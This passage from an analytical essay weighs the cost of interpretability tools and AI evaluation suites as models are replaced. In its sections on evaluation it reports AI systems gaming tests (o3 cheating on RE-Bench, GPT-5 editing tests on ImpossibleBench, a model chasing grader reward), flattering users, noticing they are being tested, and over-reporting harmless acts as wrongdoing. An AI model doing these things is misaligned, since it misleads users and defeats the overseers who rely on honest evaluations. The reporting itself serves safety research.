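| Models covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Gemma 3, all five sizes from 270M to 27B |
| Activations stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |
| Next Gemma generation | March 2025 | 2 April 2026 |
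| Time until then | About 7 months | 15 weeks |

The storage and parameter figures for the second release come from Google DeepMind (2025). The new suite covers the base and chat versions of each model. It also includes related tools for tracing how features in one layer affect those in later layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes these tools as harder to train.

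Gemma 3's tools came out nine months after the model, so they were available for only about the last quarter of the time that Gemma 3 was the newest Gemma. If findings about a model have a half-life of one year, as in the harsher case considered earlier, then by the earlier formula they lose about 43 percent of their value during a nine-month wait and about 6 percent during a one-month wait. Faster release would therefore help almost as much as cheaper training.

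Gemma 4 came out in four sizes, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* page still described the suite as a set of tools for Gemma 3, but others had already built SAEs for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists some that David Chanin released in June. Viv Shaw made a set for one of the smallest versions, which can process images and sound as well as text. In *gemma-loupe*, Shaw (2026) warns that these SAEs cover only the text layers and were trained only on English text.

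Training a single SAE takes fairly little compute. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, one processor could cover three points in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers in 39 days. The quality may differ, though, because they trained on 500 million tokens and DeepMind used 4 to 16 billion. Most of the compute for Gemma Scope went into trying to cover everything in models up to 9B, and a researcher who needs one layer of a small model can replace an outdated SAE in a day.

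### Software that works on new models

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, lets researchers read and change a model's activations while the model runs. It uses the same names for corresponding points in different models, so code written to study one model often works on another with small changes. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) thank its developers in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a study of a model that did not exist when the library came out.

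When a model has an unfamiliar design, someone has to write new code so that the library can find the right weights and use them in the right order. A fine-tuned version of a supported model, or a larger model of the same design, usually needs little or no extra work. The amount of adaptation work therefore depends on how often designs change, which is less often than companies release models.

DeepMind had the same problem with its own code, so it wrote and publicly released Mishax, a library that adapts the code to the newest Gemma models. SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs, uses the same command for the 2019 model GPT-2 and for Gemma 3, as the instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* show. The SAEs are still specific to each model, but researchers don't need to learn a new program for each set.

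SAE training has also worked on diffusion language models. Most language models write one token after another, but diffusion models start with masked text and fill in the gaps. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs on one such model, Dream-7B. The usual test of next-token prediction doesn't suit this kind of model, so the researchers measured how well Dream-7B filled in masked tokens.

### What survives fine-tuning and compression

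Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on examples of good answers. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so many of its directions should survive. A new generation is trained from scratch, so evidence from fine-tuned models is little help in predicting whether anything will carry over to it.

Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually transfer from base models to their chat versions. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B by having the chat model write 1,024 answers and reconstructing its activations with SAEs trained on either the base model or the chat model. The base SAEs harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they compared less well on fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), a measure of reconstruction error. The team guessed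 that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds a few chat-specific ones that hardly affect its next-word predictions. If so, the base SAEs may miss the very features that safety researchers care about, such as those the model uses to recognise a harmful request.

The result for Dream-7B was similar. SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model as SAEs trained directly on the fine-tuned model, except at the deepest layer.

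Developers also prune models, setting many of their weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run them. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied DeepMind's published SAEs to versions of Gemma 3 1B pruned by two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers the size of the activations each weight acts on.

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | FVU of the original SAE |
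|---|---|
| Not pruned | 0.011 |
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 0.016 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 0.024 |
| Magnitude, 30% removed | 0.024 |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | 0.077 |

The errors stayed small except when magnitude pruning removed half the weights. The average number of active features then also fell from 11.4 to 4.5, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) missed much of what it used to detect. For Gemma 2, the error rose from 0.267 to 0.283 with Wanda pruning at 30 percent, and to 0.369 with magnitude pruning. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explored another shortcut, pruning the SAE itself instead of training a new one for the pruned model.

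An old SAE that isn't good enough can still be a useful starting point. For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind made the chat SAEs by training the base SAEs further, using answers that the chat models had written. This was faster than starting again, and it lets researchers compare each chat SAE directly with its base counterpart.

A fixed SAE can also measure how much a model has changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For one comparison, the researchers trained a small SAE (256 features) on the base model alone. They applied it, unchanged, to versions saved throughout fine-tuning and used the shifts in its features to predict how misaligned the model would become. Because the SAE stayed the same, any shift came from the model,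 much as an unchanged antibody test let laboratories track changes in influenza.

Comparing versions of a model, which is needed only because models change, may be one of the better uses of SAEs. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SAEs as particularly effective for this, though possibly of limited practical value in some settings.

### What carries over to a separately trained model

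*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) is the most direct attempt covered here to reuse an SAE on separately trained models. It describes adapters that translate each model's activations into a shared space and back. The researchers trained one SAE in that space on 400,000 sets of activations from four models (Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3), then connected a fifth, OLMo, through its own adapter without retraining the SAE.

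The SAE had an FVU of 0.132 to 0.145 on the four models it was trained on and, oddly, a lower, and so better, FVU of 0.106 on OLMo, which was new to it. These figures measure only errors within the shared space, so they leave out any information the adapter lost. A better test is whether the reconstruction still works inside the original model, where the researchers report a modest loss compared with SAEs trained separately for each model.

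This evidence is encouraging but limited, because all five are open language models that presumably learned from much of the same web text. A model with new abilities may have features that none of the four had, and the shared SAE would have no direction for them. Still, a shared set of features could become a standard, much as the positions of the reference genome GRCh38 did, and researchers would then have to describe each feature only once.

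*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) connects smaller and larger models in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma families more simply, with a learned map that converts one model's activations into the other's. The same map can convert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model for use on the other. A researcher could train an SAE on the small model, where training takes less compute, and use the converted version as a starting point for the large model's SAE.

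Some groups of components, known as circuits, recur in separately trained models. The standard example is the induction head, a component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. Anthropic researchers described it in 2022. In 2026 Neuronpedia offered a tool that ranks the components of a 60-layer model by an "induction score". According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), the idea also led to better state-space models, which process text differently from the models it came from.

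It is less clear whether more complicated circuits recur. Anthropic's researchers worked out how one of their models adds numbers, and McDougall and colleagues list as an open question whether Gemma 3 4B does it the same way.

Differences between models' features are also hard to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies showing that the features an SAE finds depend heavily on its random starting point and training settings. If a feature appears in Gemma 2 but not in Gemma 3, Gemma 3 may lack it, or the second SAE may have missed it. Researchers would need to train several SAEs on each model to tell which.

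Most of these tests used small models, typically with 1 to 9 billion weights. Researchers have trained SAEs on larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can't check how well the features carry over because the companies keep the weights private.

Probes take much less work to adapt to a new model. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a model's activations to classify a request as, for instance, harmful or harmless, and it learns the weights from labelled examples. Like an SAE, a probe is built for one model, but the labels describe the requests and not the model, so researchers can reuse them for the next one. In DeepMind's test, described below, about 4,000 labelled prompts were enough to train a probe. The labelled examples still become outdated as people invent new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

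### Failures on the original model

In 2025 the team behind Gemma Scope announced that it was moving away from SAE research. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explained why in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They had looked for a practical task where SAEs would at least roughly match simpler methods, and chose detecting harmful requests.

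The researchers collected harmful and harmless prompts and disguised some with jailbreaks. They also added instructions that made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, such as a request to count the words. For the final test, they used datasets and jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the SAEs to have an advantage there because a linear probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than one that uses every activation.

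The opposite happened. A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse. Probes that used five or more features came close but still fell behind on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on real chat answers narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information, because a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

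The SAEs did prove useful for checking the data. An early version had a feature for question marks that separated the two groups of prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed this before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

The team also changed direction because other groups had found that SAEs did no better than simpler methods at steering a model or removing knowledge from it. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that researchers had probably invested too much in them. It recommended looking for cheaper ways to train them, even at some loss of quality, because of the "major up front cost".

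Heindrich and colleagues found similar problems on the chat version of Gemma 2. They looked for features that show whether the model can answer a question from the text it is given. On the data they searched, the best features were right about 80 percent of the time, and linear probes about 90 percent. Both were erratic on other data, where the features did badly on yes/no questions, for example, and the probe on questions about celebrities.

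Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the right features. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check how many an SAE recovered. Three of four popular designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth found 43 percent.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with partly random versions. In one version, training could turn each feature's direction by at most about 37 degrees from a random start. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how well people or programs could interpret their features, against 0.90 for the normal ones. At picking out simple concepts, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. The usual tests therefore can't distinguish a good set of features from a largely arbitrary one.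 SAEs may still learn something, since a random start leaves plenty of room for useful adjustment.

All three studies used SAEs made for the model under test, or made for its base version and then adapted. The change from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 therefore can't explain the failures, and most of the disappointment comes from the method itself.

But the complaint about cost is partly a complaint that models are replaced so quickly. A modestly useful suite of SAEs might repay its cost on a model that everyone used for decades, but not on one that lasts a year. Paying for upkeep doesn't solve this, because the failures suggest that the yearly benefit is small for now.

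Several researchers thought the reaction went too far. Sam Marks of Anthropic, in replies to the DeepMind post, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten an ordinary probe on this task. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where people can't collect labels that separate good reasoning from bad. For instance, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, and these are usually the same. Without examples where they differ, nobody can train a probe to tell the two apart, but someone who can read the model's features might still be able to. He put only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value on finding problems that nobody had anticipated.

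Another participant doubted that this situation would come up often, since people with the resources to do the interpretability work could also create the missing examples. The two sides seem to disagree mainly on this point. Where labels are obtainable, probes are better and take much less work to adapt to a new model, so the case for SAEs depends on how often labels can't be obtained.

Marks had used SAE features to remove a gender bias from a program that guesses people's occupations, without using any labels for gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks conceded that this made the task a weaker test than he had thought.

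In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga considers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the best attempt so far to break a model's activations into concepts, though they did not help in the blogger's own research. The post estimates that SAEs explain only about 80 percent of the variance. It suggests ways to improve them, such as using earlier tokens to decide which features should be active, but does not report results for these ideas.

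Christopher Potts, who researches interpretability at Stanford, defends the field but could not name a case in which it had clearly made AI safer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model to fix it. If he had to judge a model's risks himself, Potts would rely on behavioural tests in the near term and invest in interpretability for the longer term, when he expects these tests to become less reliable.

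Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 even though it had lowered the priority of this research. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* expresses hope that others will still find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues say they are more interested in using SAEs, for example to debug strange behaviour, than in new SAE designs.

### Keeping an old model to study

Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. With open weights, researchers everywhere can work on identical copies of a network, change one number inside it, see what happens and change it back, which biologists can't do with an animal.

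Researchers keep going back to old open models. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B about a year after Gemma 3 had replaced it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, which discusses Gemma Scope 2, came out in May 2026, a month after Gemma 4. Such work is easier to check because anyone can repeat it on the same model, often with the same SAEs.

The published tools also influence which models people study. Heindrich and colleagues worked only on Gemma 2 because few good SAEs for chat models were public. They tried some for Llama 3 but could not find answerability features in them. A suite for one model may therefore keep researchers working on that model after others have stopped using it.

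Old models are useful for testing methods. If a technique can't recover known features from artificial data, or does worse than a simple probe on Gemma 2, its supporters need a reason to expect it to do better on Gemma 4. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a technique that works on a small model may fail on a larger one or be too expensive to run.

Researchers can't use a frozen model to study how newer models do things it can't. DeepMind said it moved its tools to Gemma 3 partly to study more complex behaviour. After its negative results, the team also planned to study models that reason at length before they answer. Studying an older model that doesn't reason this way can't establish whether such reasoning is honest. And if the old model lacks a dangerous feature, the new one may still have it.

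To find out whether a result from Gemma 2 holds for Gemma 4, researchers have to repeat the measurement on Gemma 4. Repeating a single-layer study on a small model takes about a day of computing, plus the researchers' time to adapt the code and interpret the features. Repeating Gemma Scope would take another large project, and Gemma 5 might be out before it was finished.

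## Evaluation suites for AI systems

Researchers can test what an AI model does without looking inside it, so they can put the same questions to Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, whereas they have to train new sparse autoencoders for each model. Evaluators still replace their tests often, because a test can't distinguish the latest model from the one before if every new model passes it or has memorised its answers.

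An evaluation suite has three parts. The test items are the questions or tasks, with a way to recognise a correct answer. The software gives the items to a model, provides tools such as a code editor, and records what the model does. The scoring method turns those records into a number. In the terms used earlier, the items are a fixed record, the software is a tool and the scoring method is a standard.

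These parts age at different rates, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI published this set of 500 programming problems in August 2024. Each problem is a bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives this text and the project's code, and its solution counts only if the project's own tests pass. That scoring rule has not changed since the original SWE-bench of 2023.

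The software has needed more attention, though the test problems themselves became useless soonest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how it runs the problems in *SWE-bench Verified*. Its file-editing tools have lasted several generations of coding models with minor changes. But in February 2026 it upgraded the program that connects models to those tools, along with the limits on how much text the models could process. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI retested the key models and stopped showing the older results by default. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example when they need network access.

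### How test items expire

Models can get too good for a test. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, whose answers a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, has research-level problems that can take a specialist days to solve. It started with 50 problems in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

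| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | Corrected |

Astra missed one problem. QbitAI reported that Astra later solved the last problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The test had lasted fourteen months. It can still rank weaker models, but it can't show whether Astra's successor is better at mathematics than Astra.

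Answers can also leak into models' training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test for this, in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different developers about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite details of both the problem and the fix when given only a task's identifier. Developers can include this material in training data by accident because the problems and their solutions are on the public web.

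FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the project and has access to many of them, including 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI was then using for scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI can't see. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what one would expect if the access had helped.

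Finally, faults in the original items start to matter. OpenAI had engineers examine the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent had serious faults, although three experts had checked every problem before publication. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that belonged to a different request.

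That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the set. A model that solves a third of the set fails more than 330 problems, so the faults hardly affect its score. By early 2026 the best model solved 80.9 percent and failed about 95, and the faulty problems could have accounted for most of those failures. A model that solved every other problem would have reached only about 84 percent. The easiest way to score higher was to have seen the answers, because a model that remembers the original fix also knows the requirements that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

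OpenAI stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leading models' scores on that test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An audit then suggested that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

FrontierMath had similar trouble. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrections released a month later fixed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which left 43 in Tier 4. Of the original 50 in that tier, 19 had been faulty, so the 38 percent in the table probably understates what GPT-5.4 Pro could do.

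How much work a fault causes depends on where it is. By January 2026 Epoch AI had found two faults that affected Tier 4 scores, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One was in the grading program, so staff could regrade the stored answers. The other was in the wording of a problem, so they had to run every model that had scored above 10 percent on the corrected problem.

AI has made checking test items less laborious. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while a review by five engineers per task identified 249. Writing good new items still seems to need people. TREC replaces worn-out tests by closing one track and opening another, but scores on the new test can't continue the old series of scores.

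### Human hours as a scale

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, combined several sets of tasks into one series by measuring each task's difficulty as the time it takes a skilled person. Some tasks took a second, and others took eight hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed several sets because no single one is easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for one from 2025.

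METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*, which can be written as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b × log₂(H/t).

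Here *b* measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. If *b* is 0.7 and *H* is four hours, the model should succeed on about 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 9 percent of forty-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's running time, and models usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete.

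METR can replace an easy task with a hard one without changing the unit, so models tested on the old and new suites can go on the same chart. But the suite must include tasks that the newest model fails. Otherwise the model's success curve doesn't fall below 50 percent within the range of the data, and the estimate depends on extrapolation.

METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough for new models. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that leading models could already do many of them. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new suite "nearly saturated".

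The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence about the upper limit of its ability. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

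The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task would lower 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. A March 2026 correction to the fitting procedure cut some recent estimates by up to 20 percent.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. The trend could still be distorted if the harder tasks went to stronger professionals, because those tasks would look shorter than they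 are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Time horizons aren't a perfectly even measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

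On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on press coverage, reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse than people on tasks that need judgment. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. So METR can't yet rely on the models it tests to renew its suite.

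That renewal gets more expensive as models improve. If METR adds 30 tasks at the top of its range each time and pays three people to attempt each one, eight-hour tasks need 720 hours of paid work, week-long tasks 3,600, and month-long tasks (160 hours) 14,400. If horizons double every four months, models go from eight-hour to month-long tasks in less than a year and a half. METR already uses experts' estimates for tasks without reliable human times, which saves money but makes the scale less certain. In the earlier model, the yearly upkeep *u* was constant, but here it could double every few months.

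### Inspect and Petri

Most of these tests measure ability. Alignment researchers also want to know whether a model deceives people or ignores its instructions, and testing for this requires much of the same software.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, released Inspect, a free evaluation framework, in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect consists of a dataset, a "solver" that determines how the model works through each item, and a scorer. To run an existing evaluation on a new model, a user usually only has to change the model's name in a command. The Institute and its partners also maintain a public collection of more than a hundred ready-made evaluations.

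Some adaptation is still necessary. Epoch AI, which runs SWE-bench Verified on Inspect, had to add new versions of OpenAI's tools for models released after GPT-5.1 and fix how it counted tokens for Google's models. It expected none of these changes to alter existing scores. METR moved to Inspect when it enlarged its suite in January 2026, and found that the new tasks changed its results more than the new software did. The two organisations have different purposes and no stake in promoting a British government tool, so their choice of Inspect is fairly good evidence that it is useful.

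Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is built on Inspect and meant specifically for alignment. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an AI agent that discovers fraud at the company it works for. An AI model called the auditor plays the user and simulates the company's e-mail and files, while the model under test responds. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for dozens of behaviours, including deception and flattery.

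In Petri's first trial, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions to test 14 models from several developers. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. These models may only have been responding to the style of the story, so a high score in Petri is a reason to read the transcript. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version of Petri when it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

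Researchers can reuse the descriptions of situations, the scoring instructions and the program for each new model. The auditor improvises a new conversation every time, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak, although a developer could still train a model on the published situations. The weak point is the scoring, because the auditor and judge are also AI models, and their owners replace them. A newer judge may be stricter, so a change in scores could come from the judge or from the model being tested. Researchers who keep the old transcripts can have the new judge score them again. But a better auditor would have held different conversations, so they can check its effect only by running it on the old models.

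### Behaviours that recur

If each new model had different faults, alignment tests would need replacing as often as tests of ability, but there is some evidence that the same faults keep coming back.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to tell users what the users seemed to want to hear, such as by abandoning correct answers when challenged. In August 2025, several model generations later, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. Anthropic found sycophancy to some degree in every model it studied from both companies, except OpenAI's o3. The two studies used different tests, so comparing them can't show whether the problem had become smaller.

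Sharma's team also found a likely cause. Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. As long as developers train on such judgments, later models will probably also tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Knowing this cause gives a better reason to expect the problem to recur than the two observations alone, much as heavy-tailed file sizes gave a reason to expect bursty Internet traffic to last.

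Reward hacking, or gaming a test, also recurs. METR checks for it in the runs of every time-horizon evaluation and has people review the suspicious ones. In June 2025 it reported that o3 had cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, one of the suite's task sets, but in only 0.7 percent on another. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. A model's cheating on some tests is therefore a poor guide to how often it will cheat on others.

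*ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) reuses existing programming problems, including some from SWE-bench Verified, with the tests altered to contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time on one version. A memorised solution doesn't help on such a problem, so leaked items can still be useful for measuring honesty.

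More recent evidence is less systematic. In November 2026, the commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would reward, even when the user wanted something else. This is one person's impression, without an estimate of how often the behavior occurs.

Flattery and cheating are thus steadier targets than any single model, and researchers who learn to measure them can expect to use that skill again. But they are invariants only in the loose sense that the H3N2 virus's jumps were. Developers also train against the faults that published results reveal, which may remove a fault or only the form of it that the test detects. Some models can also recognise tests. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had commented on possibly being tested in about 13 percent of the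 transcripts from an automated audit.

### When the model is no longer available

Repeating an old measurement requires the old model, and companies often withdraw models within months. OpenAI added GPT-4.5 to its service for software developers in February 2025 and removed it in July. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models on METR's chart, about a year after its release. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a programming model that about a hundred research papers had used. After complaints, it kept Codex available to researchers who applied.

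A model may change while it is sold under the same name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that when GPT-4 was asked whether numbers were prime, it was right 84 percent of the time in March 2023 and 51 percent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the original test had used only prime numbers, and that the model had mainly switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no. Others could examine the dispute because Chen's team had published the model's answers.

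Stored answers let Epoch AI correct old scores without the models after it repaired its grading program, but it needed the models themselves for the reworded problem. METR's enlarged suite has a similar gap. The chart's points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still come from the old suite, and METR uses them in both the old and new trend lines.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, partly out of concern for the possible welfare of AI systems. The promise gives outside researchers no right to use the weights, so someone who doubts a published result about a retired model would have to ask Anthropic to rerun the test.

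Anthropic has gone further with one model, Claude Opus 3. After retiring it in January 2026, the company kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Researchers can therefore still query it, but they can't study its activations as they can with Gemma 2.

xAI instead published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after newer models had replaced it. Anyone with enough computing power can now run the model, whatever xAI does next. This works best for older models, because a company gives away less by publishing a model that its competitors have already surpassed. Publishing is also harder to justify for a model with dangerous abilities, because the company can't take the weights back.

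## What the cases show about the objection

Eight cases bear on the claim that shared infrastructure succeeds when its target is stationary and fails when its target moves. The genome, protein structures and most of the sky are stationary or nearly so, and the other five targets move.

| Case | What moves, and how | How fast | What people built | Who pays for upkeep | Evidence of return, and its quality |
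|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Almost nothing over time; people differ from one another | Too slowly to matter in medicine | Reference sequence, sequencing machines | Mostly public research funders | $141 per dollar, from a model that counts salaries as benefits; weak |
| Protein structures | Almost nothing; some proteins switch between known shapes | No ageing of old entries | Archive, file format, blind prediction contest | Governments | Use in drug discovery and AlphaFold; strong on use, no estimate of return |
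| Night sky | Drift in a minority of objects | From nights to decades | Surveys, image format, alert system | Governments, universities, foundations | More than 10,000 papers; a count of use |
| Influenza | Drift, and reaction to people's immunity | A vaccine strain lasts two to three years | Laboratory network, antibody test, maps | Governments, through national laboratories and WHO | Vaccines work, but nobody has isolated what surveillance adds |
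| Internet | Drift in traffic, replacement of software, reaction by engineers | Some figures changed within months, burstiness hardly at all in 14 years | Routing archive, simulator, testbeds | Universities, donors, research agencies | Counts of users and papers; weak |
| Search engines | Replacement of engines, drift in what they search | Test collections serve for years, some for a decade | Test collections, scoring method | NIST, other US agencies, participants | $3.35 to $5.07 per dollar, from a survey of 93 users; the most direct estimate |
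| Software flaws | New flaws replace old ones; attackers react to disclosure | An average flaw lasts about four years | Identifiers, catalogue, automated testing | US government, Google | More than 13,000 vulnerabilities fixed, by Google's count; costs unpublished |
| Malware | Reaction to detectors, drift in harmless software | A classifier's score nearly halved in two years | Datasets, app archive, testing software | Universities | Good measurements of decay, no estimate of return |

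In these cases, yearly costs do not rise with how fast the target changes. In 2023 the American branch of the Protein Data Bank and the National Vulnerability Database each spent about $7.5 million, although new vulnerabilities appear every day. TREC cost $1.7 million in 2009. But a budget shows only what a funder chose to pay. NIST, which runs the vulnerability database, had too little money to describe every new flaw, so its spending understates the cost of keeping up with a moving target.

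Only the genome and TREC have estimates of dollars returned per dollar spent. Battelle's figure for the genome is 28 to 42 times RTI's for TREC, but the gap is not evidence that a stationary target gives better returns, because Battelle added up spending while RTI asked users what the programme had been worth to them. An organisation with an interest in a high figure paid for each study.

### Whether stillness produced the returns

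The objection assumes that the precedents were worthwhile because their targets did not change. The Protein Data Bank is the best support for this, since its upkeep would have cost far more if proteins had changed. Lapses in funding, which are common, also do less harm when the target is stationary. A protein structure that nobody looks at for twenty years is still correct. By contrast, when the contract for enriching vulnerability records lapsed for three months, the backlog lasted two years after the lapse ended.

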